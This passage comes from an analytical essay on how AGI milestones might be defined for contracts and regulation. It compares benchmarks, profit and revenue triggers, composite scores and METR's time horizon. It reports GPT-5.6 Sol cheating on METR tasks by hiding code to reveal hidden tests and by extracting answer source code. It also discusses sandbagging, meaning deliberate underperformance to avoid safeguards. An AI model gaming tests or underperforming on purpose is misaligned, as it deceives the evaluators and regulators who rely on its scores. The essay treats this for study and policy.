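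OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly, with 44 mainly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

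| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Documents, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch, 2025 | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Best published score, 2026 | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Score of GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |

The 84.9 per cent figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and counts both wins and ties. OpenAI reported it for its own model on its own test. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

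The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis still runs new models on the GDPval tasks, but it ranks them against one another, not against human work. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, within the margin of error of models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. A regulator could use this ranking to see which model is best at office tasks, but not whether any of them outperforms the professionals.

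### Why the two tests disagree

In the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed more than nine in ten Remote Labor Index projects. This is awkward for rule-writers because, if a contract took effect when AI matched professionals at most remote work, the parties could cite different credible tests and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

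Much of the gap comes from the kind of work tested. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index must be able to judge a product by looking or listening, so the projects lean towards multimedia, where AI is weaker. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Making a building plan or an animation also requires using visual software and checking the result by eye. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured.

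The evidence is mixed on whether task length is another cause. Remote Labor Index projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did worse on longer GDPval tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on its own projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models fail at some jobs that take a skilled person minutes, such as playtesting a game, but quickly finish some coding work that would take a person a day. Measures of AI progress based on task length may therefore be a poor guide to performance on remote work as a whole.

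Both tests also define the work much more clearly than a job does. The agent receives all the information it needs at the start, and nobody changes the request halfway through. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context, which a new employee has to do every day.

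The tests also leave out much of a remote worker's week. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with clients or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100 per cent and still do worse than people at the excluded work. GDPval excludes communication between people, proprietary software and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores on such tests would mean AI had become a better assistant for separate tasks, with people spending more time on planning and checking. They do not think high scores would show that AI had become a drop-in replacement.

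The Remote Labor Index leaves out back-end programming because its evaluation platform cannot easily display it. This omission matters especially for AI risk because AI companies need far more programming than animation, so an AI could speed up AI research considerably while scoring poorly on the index. GDPval, by contrast, could trigger governance measures too early. AI already scored above 70 per cent on it in February 2026, when Brand and Burnham saw no sign that AI could take over whole professions.

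The scores also do not always rise together. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval tasks but about 90 points above it on simulated projects lasting several weeks. The longer test is closer to a job, yet under a rule that relied on GDPval alone, the newer model would have counted as less capable.

### From ten tasks to a whole job

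Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that recur every fortnight, and an AI does each one correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten right in about 60 per cent of fortnights (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To get all ten right 95 per cent of the time, it would need to do each task correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time.

An AI's errors may not be independent. If it gets each of the ten tasks right 95 per cent of the time, and errs only when it misunderstands instructions that govern all of them, its mistakes occur together, and it could get the whole job right in up to 95 per cent of fortnights. If it never makes two mistakes in the same fortnight, the figure is 50 per cent. Even an accurate score for separate tasks therefore only narrows the reliability of the whole job to that range.

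A person who got each task right 95 per cent of the time would also be unlikely to finish a long series of tasks without a mistake. But people often notice and fix their own mistakes. The Center for AI Safety reports that its agents tend to overrate their own work, so it gave them a critic.

If a human checker catches and corrects four mistakes in five, the error rate per task falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the whole job comes out right about 90 per cent of the time. In GDPval, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. At those rates, a person would need 67 hours to do the ten tasks. Reviewing the AI's work would take 18 hours, and redoing the one task in twenty that it got wrong would add about three and a half, assuming the checker misses nothing. One person could then cover three such jobs in the time it takes to do one without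 AI.

Suppose an AI does the work of a three-person team, but one person must still supervise every task. Under a definition that requires a drop-in replacement for a worker, the AI doesn't qualify, yet two of the three people might lose their jobs. A trigger meant to catch mass replacement of workers would miss this unless the rule specified how much checking is allowed.

At lower success rates, checking uses up nearly all the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than experts, but only 1.12 times faster once they counted the time spent reviewing its work and redoing its failures. They did not count the harm from catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, which includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and one such answer could outweigh many hours saved.

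Replacing the human checker with another AI would remove most of the remaining labour. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an AI judge calibrated on older models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 per cent. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so companies could use such a judge to compare models. But an employer who relied on it to check work would send clients a lot of bad work.

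### Whether the work has to change first

An old objection to job-based predictions is that a new technology replaces few people until firms reorganise around it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. For AI, a firm may have to decide who approves the AI's work, which files it may open and who answers for its mistakes. On this view, whether an AI can "drop in" depends partly on the firm, so no laboratory test of the AI can establish it.

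Aschenbrenner replied that it is weaker AI that makes reorganisation necessary. A model that can only answer questions needs people to rebuild their workflows around it, whereas one that can read the staff handbook, use the existing software and ask a colleague for help fits into arrangements the firm already has for people. He thought firms might still be adapting to the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, in which case its economic effects could come as a sudden jump.

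Developers' current claims offer some support for this. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill routine gaps in its instructions, asks a question when the answer could change the result, and continues with other work while it waits. If that is accurate, people need to do less to prepare a task for it. However, OpenAI is describing its own product, and better models will not remove every obstacle. Some documents legally require a licensed person's signature, and some clients will insist on dealing with a human.

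The reply is probably right about the direction, but the milestone still doesn't work as an early warning. A firm willing to reorganise can cut staff with an AI that would fail any drop-in test, by giving it nine tasks out of ten and keeping one employee to do the tenth and check the rest. AI laboratories are unusually well placed to do this because they understand the tools and control their own workflows. Aschenbrenner argued that automating AI research alone would be enough to speed up AI progress enormously. A laboratory could automate most of that research with an AI that ordinary offices couldn't use as a drop-in worker, and a trigger that waited for the drop-in worker would then come after the risk that most concerned him had already arisen.

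## Defining the milestone by economic effect

Some definitions use wages, profits or growth rather than referring to an individual worker. Drafters like these measures because accountants and statisticians already track them, and a court can read a set of accounts more easily than it can judge whether an AI makes a good claims handler. But accounts and statistics record what has already happened, and safeguards have to be triggered early.

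### Wages, profits and growth

The best-known economic definition is the Charter's "most economically valuable work". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) uses a stricter one, under which people must be able to quickly and affordably train the AI to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". The cost condition makes the milestone depend on wages. The paper notes that after twenty years of growth, $25 an hour in today's money might be a much more common wage. An AI that cost $25 an hour would then undercut more people than it would today, even if it had not improved.

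Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by profits in a 2023 agreement. Willison quotes The Information's account, which says OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* describes a "Sufficient AGI" provision and puts Microsoft's own share at $92 billion.

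The contract's $100 billion threshold for AGI came from a limit on investors' returns and did not require an estimate of what AI could do. If the early investors had accepted half as much, the threshold would have been $50 billion. Microsoft's figure later rose, which raised the threshold without any change in the technology.

In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive said the first thing to look for was economic growth, and dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His benchmark was a world economy growing at 10 per cent a year, although he also mentioned 7 per cent, and 5 per cent after inflation for developed countries. Patel calculated that 10 per cent would mean about $10 trillion of extra output every year. Nadella had an interest in setting a distant milestone, since Microsoft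 stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived.

The broadest version is "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined it as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* explains that this change would be far larger than what people usually mean by a "transformative" technology or a "4th industrial revolution".

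Nadella and Karnofsky both compare AI with the industrial revolution, but the industrial revolution is the standard for Karnofsky's test and would fail Nadella's. Growth during that period averaged less than 3 per cent a year, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, and was remarkable because it continued for decades. An economy growing at 3 per cent doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 10 per cent doubles in about seven.

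### Being able to earn and earning

An AI's abilities affect the economy only if somebody uses them. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* therefore distinguishes AGI, which refers to what an AI can do, from transformative AI, which refers to its effect on the world. In practice, the economic definitions mix capability and effect.

Under OpenAI's Charter, AI counts as AGI only if it does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that meeting this definition is a property of the state of the world, so trying to test for it in a laboratory is a "category error". For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people. Tests can still provide some evidence, since GDPval compares AI with professionals before any employer has to adopt it. But such tests leave out much of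 what real jobs involve, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point holds for the economy as a whole.

Karnofsky's more detailed definition of transformative AI is closer to a test of pure ability. An AI qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions. Under the one about wages, it must be able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016 or for over half of total world wages.

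Fixing the year solves a problem that the Charter's definition leaves open. When automation makes a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so the most valuable work keeps changing. Suppose AI takes over tasks that earned 60 per cent of the world's wages in 2016. By 2036 those tasks might be so cheap that they make up only 10 per cent of the value of all work. At 2036 prices, AI would do a tenth of economically valuable work and wouldn't be AGI under the Charter, although it would have passed the milestone long before on Karnofsky's 2016 list.

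According to The Decoder, the $100 billion definition also required only that OpenAI's systems be capable of generating the profits, and OpenAI's board would decide whether they were, using a method that Microsoft had to approve. But profit also depends on competition. Suppose a model saves its users $150 billion a year. A company with no competitors might charge $100 billion of that. If three rivals offer equally good models, the price could fall close to the cost of running them, and the same ability would produce almost no profit. The reported wording also has no time limit, so a modest product making $2 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion in fifty years.

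A board could have relied on investors' profit forecasts. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, so they very likely expected it to earn at least $100 billion in total. By this measure, OpenAI might already have qualified in 2026. But investors were also paying for models that OpenAI hadn't built yet, and their estimates can change much faster than the technology. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors' valuation of Anthropic fell from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances.

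Microsoft could have disputed any such forecast, and it had billions of dollars at stake. The companies might have avoided a dispute by agreeing on a forecasting method years in advance. Without one, the profit itself was the only proof that Microsoft could not reasonably have rejected. The definition referred to the ability to generate the profit, but in a dispute it would probably have worked as a test of whether the profit had been generated.

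### The lag, step by step

Five things have to happen before an ability appears in economic statistics. First, a developer trains a model that has the ability. At this point only the developer and perhaps a few outside testers know about it.

Second, somebody has to turn the model into a product. Making even a generally capable model useful usually means working on one field at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task that looks trivial to a person.

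Third, customers have to adopt the product. This has happened quickly for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. They included more than half of the Fortune 500 and over 30 per cent of the Global 2000. But many of these companies pay a single engineer more than $100,000, so wide adoption can still be shallow. Surveys can also miss how much a firm uses AI. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and a firm can answer yes whether one manager drafts letters with a chatbot or it has automated its whole accounts department.

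Fourth, the customers have to reorganise their work, as firms did for electricity and computers. Nadella told Patel that this would be "a real challenge". He recalled that before PCs, email and spreadsheets, a company like Microsoft made its forecasts by fax and memo.

Finally, statisticians have to detect the change. Governments publish growth figures some weeks after each quarter ends and may revise them for years. One year of fast growth might be a recovery from a recession, so a sensible rule would require several years of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the internet barely affected GDP, and they expect AI to take decades to spread. They think people will recognize AGI only in retrospect.

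### When a profit trigger would be met

A rule based on realised profit has to specify which measure of profit it uses, because the same business can report very different figures. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show a net loss of $80.7 billion. The operating loss, which measures the ordinary running of the business, was $693 million. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* gives an "adjusted" operating margin of about 10 per cent for the same six months, or a profit of about $1.6 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion.

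Most of Anthropic's net loss was a $72.4 billion accounting charge. The company had issued financial instruments that holders can convert into shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with its valuation. Under a trigger based on net profit, that rise in valuation would have made the milestone look further away.

OpenAI's profits are probably years off. In late 2024 it did not expect an annual profit until 2029, after losses of $44 billion, according to Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI*. SmartAsset reports a more recent forecast of about $36 billion in revenue in 2026 and nearly $280 billion of negative free cash flow between 2026 and 2030. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because free cash flow counts the cost of a data centre when the company pays for it, while profit spreads that cost over the years of use. OpenAI could therefore report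 a profit while still spending more cash than it took in.

Suppose OpenAI has a model at the end of 2026 that could earn $100 billion. Suppose also that the company makes $20 billion in its first profitable year and that its annual profit then rises by $10 billion a year. The trigger date would depend on when profits begin and whether the company must first make up its earlier losses.

| First profitable year | Earlier losses to make up | Year the total reaches $100 billion | Years after the ability appeared |
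|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | None | 2032 | 6 |
| 2031 | None | 2034 | 8 |
| 2031 | $280 billion | 2038 | 12 |

The last row treats all the negative cash flow as a loss, which is harsh. But even the first row gives a lag of six years, and at the end of 2026 ChatGPT was only four years old. Faster profit growth would not shorten the lag much. If profits started at $20 billion and doubled every year, the total would pass $100 billion in the third profitable year instead of the fourth. Most of the delay comes from the years before any profit, when a company is spending heavily to build more capable models.

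### The case for counting money

Revenue responds much sooner than profit. Anthropic's revenue was about $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, according to the company, $17.0 billion in the third. A trigger set at $10 billion a quarter would have been met by the end of June, and anyone could have checked this in the prospectus the company published on 26 October. This growth is hard to reconcile with the view that AI's economic effects must take decades, at least for the adoption step.

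Revenue is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, but it can't easily persuade thousands of companies to pay for something useless. Publicly traded American companies must publish audited annual accounts and face lawsuits or prosecution if they lie in them. Auditors usually check quarterly figures less thoroughly, and private companies don't have to publish their accounts. OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and SmartAsset reports that its chief executive thinks a listing is unlikely before 2027. Until it lists, outsiders have to rely on leaks and whatever the company chooses to release.

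A revenue trigger would still need careful wording. Companies often quote a run rate, which projects recent revenue over a year. Anthropic's third quarter gives a run rate of $68 billion, but its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was only about $33 billion. Growth can also slow abruptly. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 145 per cent from the first quarter to the second, but by 47 per cent from the second to the third. Some of the revenue may come from distillation, in which other developers use Claude's answers to train their own models. Those sales are a poor measure of how much of the economy's work Claude does.

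The lateness of an economic trigger matters less if its purpose is to share out the gains. A government cannot tax profits that don't exist yet, and it loses little by waiting for them. The same reasoning supports windfall clauses, in which companies promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Lateness matters more for safeguards, because protecting a model's weights six years late is useless if a thief copied them in the first year.

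Even for redistribution, AI companies' profits may be the wrong measure. Nadella expects the big winners to be the industries that use AI, not the technology companies. If competition keeps AI cheap, an insurer could replace half its staff and keep most of the savings while the developer barely broke even. A trigger based on the developer's profit might then never be met, and the people who had lost their jobs would get nothing from it. The share of national income that goes to wages would be a better measure. A trigger based on that share would still come late for someone who lost a job in 2028, so unemployment support should not depend on the trigger.

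### Dangerous models that earn nothing

Economic measures are least useful when a developer keeps a model to itself. A model that speeds up AI research inside a laboratory brings in no revenue, and customers don't know it exists. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, that using AI to accelerate its own research may make its models improve faster than its ability to develop safeguards.

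Revenue could even fall as this danger grew. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its computing power to serve customers and 40 per cent for research. Its newest model turns out to be excellent at research, so the company moves a quarter of the computing power that serves customers, 15 per cent of the total, to research. If prices stay the same, revenue drops by a quarter just as automated research accelerates. A regulator using revenue to measure the risk would conclude that it had fallen.

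Sales also don't measure danger during training. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns while it was racing to meet demand for Claude. The new model had not yet earned anything, and Anthropic's rising revenue came from models already on sale. A company could also earn billions from a model that answers routine customer complaints and poses little risk of catastrophe.

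Theft and state use cause similar problems, because the developer's accounts would not show that a government had stolen a model and used it to break into power stations. Karnofsky allowed for some of this, since another of his three conditions covers AI surveillance and autonomous weapons advanced enough to drive a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone sells them. The remaining condition covers AI that can do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology of that importance, but it applies only if the technology "ultimately becomes widely credited" with the change. That test requires hindsight, so a regulator could not use it when deciding whether to let a company switch on a new model.

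A developer's spending is a more promising measure of its internal AI use than its sales. Each quarter, the developer could report how much computing power it gives to AI systems that do research, compared with how much it uses to serve customers. A sharp rise in the research share would suggest that the developer considers those systems valuable, regardless of what customers pay for them. However, this measure would depend on honest reporting, because there would be no customer payments to check the figures against.

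## Measuring with a single score

A developer can test a model before anyone has paid for it, so test scores are available sooner than profit and growth figures. A single score is also easy to write into a contract, for example "when a model scores 75". Several research groups have tried to sum up general ability in one number. These numbers all depend on which tasks are included, how they are weighted and the test conditions, and a rule that specifies only the number leaves those choices open.

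### A percentage of the way to AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors, scores AI systems against a well-educated adult on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent is AGI. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points. They come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of research into how people's results on different mental tests relate to one another.

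| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability breaks down into narrower ones with their own points, such as two for knowledge of history and one for moving a mouse quickly and accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. A top score requires mastering every area tested, and many people with degrees would presumably fall short.

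*A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two honest graders could give the same model 74 and 76, so whether it met a contract's threshold of 75 would depend on which grader the parties had hired. In August 2026 the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 as examples, so the parties would have to arrange the grading of newer models themselves.

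*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that psychologists settled the score's ten abilities in advance, so nobody can drop the ones a model fails without openly revising the definition. Most scores lack this protection, but it covers only the list of abilities. People working on AI later chose how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

### Combining ten abilities into one number

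The total is a plain average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system with no long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia, could still reach 90 per cent, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system scoring 90 per cent on speed gets nine points even if it cannot retain anything between sessions.

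Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the average with a family of averages that depend on a number *p*:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The terms s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores out of 100. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* give the weak abilities more influence. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0 and equals the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores. For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58 with the ordinary average (a point above the total in the table), 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. Averaging the results over *p* from −1 to 1 gives 24.

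GPT-5's score of 16 depends heavily on the number Fourati substitutes for zeros. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make the mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If the replacement were 1 point out of 100, GPT-5 would score about 39.

Drafters would face the same choice of formula. Suppose a rule takes effect at a score of 75, and a hypothetical model scores 100 on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; 90 on reasoning; 80 on working memory, vision and hearing; 70 on speed and memory retrieval; and 30 on memory storage.

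| Rule | Result | Is the trigger met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 75 | 80 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of at least 75 | 76 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean of at least 75 | 71 | No |
| Lowest ability at least 75 | 30 | No |
| At least 25 in every ability | Passes all ten | Yes |
| At least 50 in every ability | Fails one | No |

A lawyer for either side could defend any of these rules. A required minimum fits the idea of general intelligence best, since a system that can't retain what it learns is hardly general. But it gives little warning, because it has no effect until the last gap closes and then takes full effect at once. If the developer raised the memory storage score from 30 to 50, the average would rise by only two points, but the model would meet the minimum of 50. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might come as an add-on module, so that gap could close in one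 release. An average gives more warning, but it would count some models with very uneven abilities as AGI.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks without choosing their weights by hand. It works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and models score higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. The method resembles item response theory, which Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes as placing people and test questions on one scale for a trait that nobody can observe directly.

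In its basic form, the statistical model predicts a score from the gap between capability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the AI model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.15, a model at 130 would score 18 per cent, one at 150 would score 82 per cent, and one at 170 would score 99 per cent. The first 20-point gain in capability adds 64 percentage points to the benchmark score, and the second adds 17.

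A single benchmark therefore works well only near its own difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that designers can spread the questions over a wider range, but each level then has fewer questions and the results are noisier. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. The index avoids this problem by linking easier tests to harder ones. GPT-5 mini, for instance, scored 78 per cent on a mock school mathematics competition and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. Results like these let Epoch extend the scale after the easier test stops being useful.

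A legislature would struggle to use the scale because, as Epoch AI warns, its scores are meaningful only for comparing models. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A threshold of 170 would therefore be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a minister couldn't tell from that what a model at the threshold can do. People are also hard to place on the scale, because some tests that are hard for AI are trivial for them. When Epoch adds a benchmark, it has to estimate again how difficult the benchmarks are, so an old model's score can change without anyone retesting it.

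The index may be more useful for measuring speed. A rule could take effect when scores start rising twice as fast as before, which is directly relevant to the risk of AI speeding up AI research. METR estimated such a speedup for Anthropic in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A trigger set at twice the old rate would fall in the middle of that range, so no one could say with confidence whether Anthropic had met it. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate because it included unreleased models and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

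### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in hours of human work, which is much easier to explain. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains that the time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent. It does not measure how long the model itself works.

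The choice of success level matters a great deal. If a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success double each time the tasks get half as long, it succeeds on 67 per cent of eight-hour tasks and 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is four hours. If a contract required "a horizon of one working day" without giving the level, this model would meet it at 50 per cent but not at 80 per cent.

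The tasks come mostly from software engineering and research. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set, Time Horizon 1.1, had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. A few tasks can therefore determine the result at the top of the range.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts. The last column of the table uses an invented trigger of 40 hours, or one working week.

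| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Neither extreme seems right for a safety rule, because counting the cheating as success credits the model with engineering work it did not do, while counting it as failure ignores a skill regulators ought to care about, since breaking into the test environment is a form of hacking.

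METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other OpenAI benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable expert judgment, but a contract that referred only to the time horizon would not have allowed for it.

METR revised its method again in November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on work that a computer can check, such as coding, but did worse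 on judgment. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The older time horizon may therefore have overstated how close models were to running research by themselves. A rule that cited "METR's time horizon" without specifying a version would have changed meaning that month.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

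ARC-AGI-3, the latest in Chollet's series of tests, consists of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about 500 members of the public played the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. The score measures how efficiently an AI plays compared with that baseline.

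People can solve all of the games, but a typical person does not score 100 per cent. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who gave up on it, which probably explains part of the gap. A drafter who wanted to set a threshold at "human level" would have to choose between 48 and 100 per cent.

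The score also depends on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, using features the developer built. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

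| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model scored from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent on the same test. Even with no reasoning, it did far better with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The best Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $18,800 against $26,100.

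OpenAI had complained about this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and discarded its oldest messages once the history grew long. When they fixed both, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The complaint was fair, but the change of harness led to misleading comparisons. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9 per cent figure, and many reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large gain.

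ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A safety rule should use the Provider Adapter score, since anyone who wanted to do harm with a stolen model would be unlikely to limit its abilities. Even this score may understate what a model can do. In a third set-up, where Astra could run its own code, it wrote a small toolkit for each game. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real-world situations.

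### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. People change their behaviour to move the number, which then stops tracking what it used to.

Companies train to the test when a high score brings customers and prestige. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on questions very similar or identical to those in the test. The score then rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

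Where a high score brings costly safeguards, companies have an incentive to score low, as Anthropic had under its earlier policy. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, need not involve lying. A developer could run the test on the Standard harness at low effort, try only a few prompts or submit a version without its memory module. Under a rule that required a minimum score in every ability, leaving out one feature would be enough to avoid triggering it. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test.

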